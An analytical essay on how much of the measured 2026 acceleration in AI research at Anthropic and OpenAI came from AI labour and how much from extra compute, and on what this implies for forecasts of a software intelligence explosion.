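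Developers can also train their models on tasks that a computer can mark automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic marking is possible, and cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Agents might therefore improve quickly at the speedrun without getting much better at deciding which idea deserves an expensive test.

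Some work at AI companies, such as making a finished model cheaper to run, is as easy to check as the speedrun. Results from small tasks may be a good guide to progress on that work. They probably overstate how much agents would speed up the search for new model designs, unless small tests also reliably show which designs work in large models.

### Giving researchers different amounts of compute

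*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, proposes measuring these effects directly. An experimenter could give researchers random amounts of compute and compare how many improvements they find. Randomizing matters because companies normally give more chips to the projects they think most promising, so comparing existing teams would mix the effect of more chips with the effect of better ideas.

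Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing algorithms from small runs at larger sizes, as Gundlach and colleagues did over a limited range. They propose another set of experiments that would vary the training data and the algorithms separately. If most past progress came from better data, they would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely.

As of September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed a randomised trial of labour and compute among the evidence they wanted. They suggest making it cheaper by using AI agents instead of people. An experimenter could also give one group ten or a hundred times as many agents as another, which would show how far labour can replace compute much more clearly than doubling a human team would.

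The existing agent tests don't separate the effect of more thinking from the effect of more chips. METR's budgets covered thinking and experiments together, and Prime Intellect gave every run eight chips. A proper trial would vary the amount of thinking and the number of chips separately. It would also account for agents duplicating each other's work, since ten copies that all find the same improvement would make labour look less useful than it might be with better coordination.

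The experimenter would also need to repeat the trial with larger models. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates disagree because one assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Repeating the trial would test that assumption by showing whether agents restricted to small tests still found improvements that worked. At the largest sizes, each repeat would take as much compute as training a leading model, which only a few companies can afford.

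## The acceleration measured inside AI companies in 2026

There is no randomised trial of how extra chips affect research, so the closest evidence comes from companies where AI has begun to speed up AI research. In November 2026, partial information about two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, became public. Progress had become much faster at both, but it is hard to tell how much of this came from AI systems and how much from the chips that ran those systems and their experiments.

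### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fuller account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

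Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. METR said a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have been surprising.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how difficulty varies across the test tasks, the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

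When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The difference may mean that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He adds that these models make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump after which progress continued at its old pace, an argument that the public models alone would allow. The 1.9 estimate compares two average rates, so it shows a faster pace but not self-sustaining acceleration.

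### A late arrival or a new cause

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It calls this estimate very uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes another cause: Anthropic may have gotten the benefit of large-scale reasoning training, in which models learn by trial and error to reason at length, a year after OpenAI did. OpenAI's scores on the public index started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained this way. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's scores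 showed no such change in 2024, but a similar one in late 2025.

This explanation fits METR's view of late 2025 better than its view of October 2026. It would also change what the acceleration means for the self-improvement loop, because, as Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report*, anyone who doubts AI's contribution to research labour has to conclude that each unit of research effort produced more progress than expected. Whether AI contributed more labour or research effort was more productive, one link in the loop is stronger than it seemed, but that doesn't establish that each point on the index adds the 15% to research effort that acceleration would require.

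### What Anthropic removed

Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, the company didn't want confidential details to help its competitors move faster. METR could say where its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but not what that evidence was.

An earlier report shows how much the public version can leave out. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than double. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below twofold and said a speedup above twofold was plausible, though the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private report.

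*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But training compute did keep growing, and it contributed to progress both before and after October 2025.

METR's public report is much less informative about experimental compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Karthik Tadepalli's criticism, mentions only one other statement about research compute, METR's view that compute for experiments would not be a significant bottleneck over the next twelve months. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A company that can get all the chips its researchers ask for has no compute bottleneck, but its progress may still depend on those chips.

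### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have more than doubled the speed of the researchers. Cotra (2026) calculates by how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is now at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the hidden evidence.

Cotra starts from effective compute, which combines training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If each used to double once a year, effective compute doubled twice. For effective compute to double four times a year while training compute still doubles once, efficiency must double three times, so algorithmic progress must become three times as fast. If efficiency had accounted for two-thirds of the earlier growth, algorithmic progress would have to become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's part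 in it are uncertain.

Labour is only one input to algorithmic progress. Cotra gives labour and experimental compute equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1:

research effort = labour<sup>0.5</sup> × experimental compute<sup>0.5</sup>

If experimental compute grows no faster than before, the whole speed-up has to come from labour, which must grow by a factor equal to the square of the speed-up. A speed-up of 2 to 3 times therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

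Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Growth in staff and chips used to make up for this. At the faster pace, companies use up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to multiply labour by a growing factor to maintain that pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of faster progress, researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies what a human researcher gets done, is about 10. This is like giving every researcher ten days of work for each calendar day, which helps more than hiring ten times as many people.

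The squaring depends on the elasticity. The table uses Whitfill and Wu's formula with equal weights and leaves out the last step.

| Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Labour needed at elasticity 1 | At 0.67 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 6 times | No amount is enough |
| 2.5 | 6 times | 14 times | No amount is enough |
| 3 | 9 times | 42 times | No amount is enough |

So if experimental compute stayed on its old path, Anthropic's acceleration rules out an elasticity of 0.5 or less. Davidson also argues that a twofold speed-up from extra labour disproves the strong bottleneck views he has heard from economists. But he still finds it plausible that compute becomes a bottleneck somewhat later, or that progress slows if companies can't keep enlarging their training runs. He only slightly changed his view of how far labour can replace experiments.

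### Polls, surveys and lines of code

Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Part of the reason was that they were inexperienced with the tools, which is unlikely to be true of people at Anthropic in late 2026.

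Anthropic's surveys have other weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed one used in a February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey about the later Mythos Preview, 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the tools around it. Two more such answers would have raised the share from 22% to 33%.

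The questions are also ambiguous. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain in March, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, examines what that could mean. Taken literally, the figure means that AI is as useful as giving each employee four hours for every hour worked, including hours spent in meetings or thinking. Greenblatt considered that very unlikely. A respondent might instead mean that the day's tasks would have taken four times as long by hand, even though some weren't worth doing by hand. Thomas Kwa of METR gives examples of such tasks from his own workplace, including redoing a project's entire statistical method for one check.

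Kwa used the amount of code merged at Anthropic to estimate the uplift. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI doesn't help with the other half. If the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work is 1, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

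His result barely depends on that elasticity. The uplift is 2.75 if code and other work are strong complements, with an elasticity of 0.5, and 2.91 if they are substitutes, with an elasticity of 2. In the first case, researchers must have become 23 times faster at coding and moved most of their time to other work. In the second, they are only 4.8 times faster at coding but spend 83% of their time on it.

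The quality of the code affects the estimate more. If AI mostly speeds up unimportant code, the uplift is between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, a rough figure from METR's 2025 trial, the uplift falls to around 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling.

That is far below 10. By Kwa's formula, a tenfold uplift would require 100 times as much code if nothing else sped up, or eight times as much code with researchers doing everything else 12.5 times as fast. Kwa's estimate is for the spring and Cotra's is for October, so the uplift may have grown. But even if the volume of code had doubled again by October, the formula would give an uplift of only 4.

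### If the experiments grew too

The gap between these estimates would be much smaller if Anthropic had also given its researchers more chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it had every reason to. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × experimental compute<sup>0.45</sup>

Suppose AI doubles what researchers get done. There are now twice as many ideas to test per experimental chip, so extra chips are worth more. If their price stays the same, the company gains by buying more until it has doubled its experimental compute too. Progress then doubles, because 2<sup>0.55</sup> × 2<sup>0.45</sup> = 2. Measured in doublings, more labour accounts for 55% of the gain and more compute for 45%.

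Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. The result attributes 44% of the total acceleration to AI and 36% to experimental compute. The remaining 20% is still attributed to other causes.

The same reasoning changes Cotra's calculation. If experiments grow in step with labour, speeding up algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times takes only 2 to 3 times the labour, instead of 4 to 9 times, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 falls within that range. The agreement is suggestive but could easily be luck, because his figure is for an earlier period and excludes any help outside coding.

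One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Another described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". Running many more experiments requires more chips, unless researchers make the experiments smaller.

Tadepalli infers the amount of experimental compute Anthropic added from what a sensible company would do, and none of this evidence measures it. The extra compute has to come on top of normal growth, which was already supporting the old pace. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* covers the company's total spending. If experimental compute also used to grow fourfold a year, doubling it relative to trend within a year would mean eightfold growth. Anthropic could have done this by moving chips from other work, which total spending wouldn't show.

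Regular figures on how Anthropic divides its chips would settle the matter. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing them and includes a snapshot of the company's current numbers. A snapshot can't show growth, so outsiders would also need the same figures from before October 2025.

The answer also affects whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its safety rules. According to Cotra, the threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. She thinks the company has crossed it. If more than a third of the gain came from extra experiments, it is less clear that Anthropic has met the condition about AI being the cause.

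### The price of extra chips

The weakest part of Tadepalli's argument, as he acknowledges, is the assumption that each extra chip costs the same, however many Anthropic wants. The company has to buy chips in a tight market or take them from training and paying customers. If each chip costs more than the last, Anthropic will add fewer, and more of the acceleration is due to AI.

The table extends his formula to rising prices. The last column keeps METR's 20% for other causes.

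| Rise in the price of the next chip with each doubling of experimental compute | AI's share of the joint effect of AI and experiments | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5-fold | 72% | 57% |
| 2-fold | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5-fold | 81% | 64% |
| 4-fold | 85% | 68% |

Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the price rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling, which matches the middle column. In the last column, the one comparable with his 44%, even a fourfold rise doesn't bring the share to 80%. But a moderate rise still gives AI more than half of the credit, so his headline result is less secure than his broader point that hardware contributed.

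Anthropic might also have been slow to shift chips to experiments. AI's share of the joint effect would reach 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. With a twofold uplift, that means increasing experimental compute by about 24% instead of 100%. Tadepalli would be "shocked" by this, since how to divide compute is among the most important decisions such a company makes.

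Other changes to the assumptions raise hardware's share. If labour and experiments are complements, the company has more reason to increase them together, and AI's share of the joint effect stays below 75% even when the price rises fourfold. AI's share of the whole acceleration falls to 27% if prices are constant and labour's weight is only a third, as spending before 2026 suggests.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

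OpenAI's evidence comes from measuring its models directly, before they learn to reason or follow instructions. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that AI companies track log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the logarithm is natural, a model that gave every correct next token a probability of 37% would have a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and one that gave it 47% would have a log-perplexity of about 0.76.

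According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Small differences on this scale can therefore matter a lot.

OpenAI released scores for 13 models tested on the same text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

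The late arrival of reasoning training can't explain this directly, because the scores are for models that haven't had it yet. Larger training runs might explain it. In general, though, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before, so progress should gradually slow if compute grows steadily. An acceleration would require either much faster growth in compute or better algorithms and data.

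How much faster compute would have to grow depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. If OpenAI's pretraining compute grew fivefold a year before 2026, as it did for leading models in general, each tenfold increase reduced log-perplexity by about 0.03. Reducing it by 0.156 a year would then require a 90,000-fold increase in compute every year, which is impossible.

But OpenAI may not have been trying very hard to improve pretraining in those years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training.

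The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 may be a better guide. If GPT-4 had ten times the effective compute, that tenfold increase produced a fall of 0.08. At that rate, effective compute must grow about 90-fold a year to produce a fall of 0.156 a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, algorithms and data would have to contribute the remaining factor of 18, compared with Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year for the whole training process.

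A single large increase in hardware could also explain most of the fall. If OpenAI kept its pretraining runs small until 2025 and then made them 50 times larger, the extra chips would account for a fall of about 0.14. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model for its time, scored about the same as the later GPT-5.5, which is some evidence that size can have this effect. Deciding between these possibilities would require knowing how much compute went into pretraining each model. METR's finding about training compute at Anthropic doesn't apply to OpenAI.

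The factor of seven is uncertain. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were harder to predict, the scores would understate progress before 2026 and make the later acceleration look larger than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that its test set is small.

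### Chips that do the research

Besides allowing extra experiments and larger training runs, hardware could have contributed to the acceleration by running AI systems that do research work. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. This implies that the share began at 1% or less, since it can't have ended above 100%.

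Suppose the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models rose from 0.1% to 10% in six months. If its research compute also tripled each year, in line with its total spending on compute, coding models would have had about 170 times as much compute by the end, and everything else, including experiments, would have had about 56% more. OpenAI could have added that much AI labour without giving up any experiments, but only because its stock of chips was growing.

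Growth of this kind can't last long. In the example, another tenfold increase in the share would leave nothing for experiments. The 100-fold figure also measures OpenAI's inputs rather than its output, and some of the extra inference probably produced code of little value.

### What a limit on chips would have changed

According to Barlark, Tadepalli's charitable explanation for METR's 80% figure is that METR may have credited AI with the effect of the extra experiments because Anthropic would have had no reason to run them without AI. This is a reasonable way to assign credit, but it doesn't show whether the company needed the chips.

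The difference is clearest when a twofold uplift comes with twice the experimental compute. By Tadepalli's formula, the two together make research twice as fast. Anthropic would not have bought the extra compute without the uplift, so AI caused the whole gain. But with the uplift alone, research would have become only 1.46 times as fast.

A strict limit on hardware would have reduced the gain further, because chips for the AI researchers would have had to come from the experiments. If they took 10% of the experiments' chips, research would have become 1.4 times as fast, or only 1.24 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights.

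On these assumptions, hardware may have supplied more than half of the acceleration, although it did not start it. Given METR's evidence on training compute, bigger final training runs are unlikely to have been the cause at Anthropic, but they could have been at OpenAI. Both companies added research chips while AI took over more of the work, so the twofold speed-up is probably larger than the same AI systems would have achieved on the companies' existing chips.

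## Forecasts of how much hardware will matter

Every forecast of AI progress depends on an assumption about what happens when the supply of chips grows more slowly or stops growing. Some forecasters assume that automated researchers can sustain progress with the chips they have, while others assume that progress slows along with the hardware. Their forecasts differ by years, and much of the difference comes from this assumption.

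### Davidson's compute-centric model

In his 2023 model of AI takeoff, Tom Davidson measured the distance to general machine intelligence in effective compute. He started with a probability distribution for the training compute that AI would need to do every cognitive task. Cotra had built the same kind of distribution from biological anchors. AI that could do only 20% of those tasks would need less compute. In the model, the length of the takeoff depends on the gap between the two amounts and how quickly developers cross it.

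If the gap is a factor of 10,000 and effective compute grows tenfold a year, developers need four years to close it. If AI doubles the pace of progress once they are halfway, the second half takes one year instead of two, and they need only three years in total.

Davidson's model includes spending on chips and research that improves them. As AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up research on chips and algorithms, so it can do the remaining tasks sooner. According to a comment on *the ai explosion might never happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, AI in the model took a median of 2.9 years to go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing 100%, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. The supply of chips keeps growing during that time, so these figures don't show how long the step would take with a fixed stock of chips.

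### Simulations with the chips held constant

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden simulate AI progress at a company whose compute stays constant. The simulations begin when the company deploys AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast.

They compared the results with recent AI progress, which they attribute equally to hardware and software. Three years of overall progress in one year therefore means six years' worth of software progress.

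| Progress, at the recent overall rate | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the one-year results to 60% and 20%, and don't put much faith in the exact numbers. Four inputs produce them.

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
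| Software doublings per doubling of total research labour | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Possible efficiency gain before software reaches its limits | 10<sup>6</sup>- to 10<sup>16</sup>-fold | 10<sup>11</sup>-fold |
| Doublings in the pace of progress when the number of researchers doubles | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

The initial speed-up matters most for the one-year results. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so six years of software progress is 24 doublings. Fitting these doublings into one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. With the median eightfold speed-up, the 24 doublings take nine months even if progress never accelerates again.

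The range they chose for the initial speed-up gives about a 60% chance of exceeding a factor of six, and a 17% chance of exceeding the factor of 20 that ten years of progress would require. These probabilities are close to the results of the full simulation, so the other inputs seem to roughly cancel out over a year. Later acceleration matters more over four months. About 21% of simulations start fast enough to fit three years of progress into that time at a constant pace, but 41% achieve that much progress.

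The 60% therefore depends heavily on how much 900 times the labour can achieve without more chips. Five AI researchers who answered a survey guessed that overall progress would become between 2 and 20 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden convert these guesses into a central estimate that software progress would become 10 times as fast. A formula that gives labour and compute equal weight, sets the elasticity of substitution between them to 1 and allows for duplicated work produces an estimate of 15 times. Davidson and Houlden settle on 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easy improvements.

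The table repeats that calculation with lower elasticities.

| Elasticity of substitution | Initial speed-up |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 times |
| 0.83 | 7 times |
| 0.67 | 3.5 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |

With an elasticity of 0.67, even unlimited labour would make software progress only four times as fast, so three years of progress could not fit into one. A forecaster who believes in a strong compute bottleneck should therefore reject the 60%, whatever they think about the other inputs.

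Fixed hardware also lowers the return to research. Davidson and Houlden began with an estimate from computer vision, where software doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research labour. They raised it to about 4, because efficient training also makes models more capable and because developers can improve models after the main training run. They then cut it to 3 because the compute for experiments would stop growing.

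They cut the return again, to 1.7, to account for losing the easy discoveries that come with new scales of hardware. They based the size of this cut on two measurements of progress in image recognition. Efficiency doubled every nine months by Epoch AI's estimate, but every 16 months when OpenAI measured it at a fixed level of capability. A final allowance for ideas getting harder to find lowered the return to 1.2. Since progress slows if the return is below 1, a slightly larger penalty for fixed hardware would reverse the median result.

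The basic simulation also sets no minimum time for a round of improvement. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord argues that growth can't head towards infinity at a finite date unless the time for each round rapidly approaches zero. Training runs and large experiments make that difficult. Davidson and Houlden simulated a version in which companies have to retrain their models, and still found that three years of progress would probably fit into one. Ord's objection therefore matters more for predictions of growth towards infinity than for predictions of a threefold speed-up.

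### A forecast in which compute sets the pace

By contrast, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that algorithms improve only through experimental compute. It forecasts METR's time horizon, which it models as depending on effective compute. Extra labour, human or artificial, has no effect in the model, so a software intelligence explosion is ruled out by assumption.

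If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at a fixed multiple of that rate. Training compute and efficiency then both follow the growth of total research and training compute, so

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the horizon. They estimated c from OpenAI, whose compute and time horizons had both grown exponentially for years.

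They then took OpenAI's projection of its spending up to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that the slower rate continues. Under that assumption, a model that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend implies.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them happens after it begins. Suppose the horizon has been doubling every seven months and then starts doubling every 14. A milestone six doublings away when the slowdown begins would arrive 3.5 years late, and one 12 doublings away would arrive seven years late.

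Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of language models whose members have similar algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Ten times the compute gave about 2.8 times the horizon in both families, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. When they allowed for this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

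Another version of the model includes human researchers. In this version, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But the researchers are OpenAI's staff, whose number grows 1.6-fold a year. A company that can multiply its research labour with AI might lose much less from a compute slowdown.

The historical fit is also weak evidence that compute causes the growth, since staff grew steadily too. METR's own forecast, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), was milder. The paper, which introduced the time horizon, predicted that limits on compute would slow the horizon's growth somewhat and that more investment in algorithms would partly offset the slowdown. It also predicted substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours.

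Horizons have since grown faster than either paper's baseline. METR reported in November 2026 that they were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. If that rate continues, models will reach one month of work, about 167 hours, in the second half of 2027, before the projected compute slowdown begins, so the slowdown would not delay this milestone.

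The horizon's faster growth also counts against strict proportionality. Under strict proportionality, compute growth would have had to rise from fivefold to almost 25-fold a year for the horizon to grow almost twice as fast. METR has changed its test tasks, so the comparison is imperfect, but more chips are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The forecast of what happens when compute growth slows remains untested.

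### How fast the supply of chips is growing

Growth in the world's supply of AI chips has already slowed from its peak. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI adds that growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips.

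A company can increase its compute faster than the world's supply grows only by taking a larger share of that supply. If its largest training run needs 1% of the world's new capacity and grows fivefold a year while the supply grows 2.5-fold, its share doubles annually. The run would need 64% of the supply after six years and more than all of it after seven. Training compute therefore can't keep growing at its recent pace for long unless chip production accelerates.

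In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about 12 months. The delay depends on when companies can no longer increase their share.

These numbers overstate the scarcity of chips that run AI systems. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while computing power measured in arithmetic operations grew 2.6-fold (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). If computing power for experiments grows at the slower rate, companies can add automated researchers much faster than experiments for them to run. But Sevilla (2026) finds that demand for model-generated text appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it (*Is a compute crunch coming?*).

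A shortage of packaging, memory or electricity could slow the supply further, because a chip is useless until a factory has packaged it with its memory and a data centre can power it. Companies also need investors to fund data centres years before the centres earn anything, and local residents can delay or block construction. Cunningham and colleagues mention power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits.

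So far the industry has kept expanding. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and the total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were also more powerful. One quarter of data from one company is not enough to establish a new trend, but it shows that better chips can partly make up for a limit on how many chips factories can make.

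### What a deliberate shortage would do

Another way to estimate how much hardware matters is to ask how long progress would be delayed if companies used less of it to improve AI. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies use no more than 15% of their compute to make AI more capable, with the rest going to customers, safety research and other uses. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

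In Larsen and Dean's example of a company before the cap, 64% of compute goes to work on capabilities, so the cap would cut that compute by a factor of 4.3. If chip supply grows 2.5-fold a year, it takes about 19 months to grow that much. A delay of only a year implies that hardware matters a great deal but that companies could partly make up for losing it. Larsen and Dean published quickly and say they are not very confident in the details.

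### What experts and insiders expected

Surveys let people weigh all these considerations without building a model. In METR's 2025 pilot study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predictions, gave it 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

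The experts' 20% can be consistent with Davidson and Houlden's 60%, because the 60% applies only after AI has fully automated research. A forecaster could accept both by giving full automation a one-in-three chance of happening soon enough, provided that nothing else could triple the pace. With Clark's 60% for automation, the combined chance would be 36%. Clark's forecast is about what AI will be able to do, not how long it would have to wait for chips.

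METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast as before, while people still did part of the research. This makes the superforecasters' 8% look too low, though the estimate covers only one company and tasks that are easy to grade. It is less useful for judging how much hardware matters, because Anthropic was probably adding research chips at the same time. Clark's deadline is still two years away.

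The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, defends his prediction of superintelligence by 2030. His main argument, as quoted by Smith (2026) in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, is that AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times in AI research, as it can in mathematics, where it suddenly became very good. The comparison is good for small experiments but weaker for ideas that researchers can check only with a large training run.

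### Lambert's case for friction

Nathan Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, accepts in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that AI already speeds up AI research, but he expects progress to look more linear than exponential. He argues that an intelligence explosion requires AI to keep improving itself, each generation to bring larger gains than the last, and the process to lose no efficiency as it continues. He thinks friction will undermine all three conditions.

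He claims that applying more chips and agents to a problem produces more repetition and waste. This argument about diminishing returns would apply even to a company with unlimited chips. If he is right, hardware is less of a bottleneck than it seems, because buying more of it wouldn't help much.

Much of Lambert's case concerns which research AI can automate. Agents are good at improving one score, such as how accurately a model predicts text, but a better score doesn't always make a model more useful. The best human researchers make many ideas work together. In the later stages of training, he says, over 90% of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else.

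Results from later agents weaken this argument a little. In Prime Intellect's tests, Claude Fable 5 found pairs of changes that helped only in combination, but it was still working towards a single score. The acceleration at Anthropic is stronger evidence against Lambert's expectation of steady progress, though whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. A straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index means effective compute is growing exponentially.

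### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects progress to be extremely rapid compared with almost any other technology.

Smith summarises the case as four arguments. Only one, that faster progress will require exponentially more compute and money, concerns hardware. The others are that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability speeds up research less than the last, and that progress hasn't accelerated. The compute argument depends on the one about diminishing returns, because companies wouldn't need exponentially more chips to keep up the pace if ideas didn't get harder to find.

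METR's report on Anthropic, published six weeks later, is direct evidence against Naam's claim that progress hasn't accelerated. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that progress has accelerated, though they doubt that an intelligence explosion is likely. They add that each unit of progress has cost more than the last, which supports Naam's point about diminishing returns.

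Naam's factor of 5 to 10 is harder to defend. He links it to the model of Cunningham and colleagues, but their figures imply a shortfall of less than a factor of two, since each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by about 9% and acceleration requires 15%. Under Naam's range, each point in that model would raise research effort by only 1.4–2.8%. The 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 would then have made research only 25–56% more productive.

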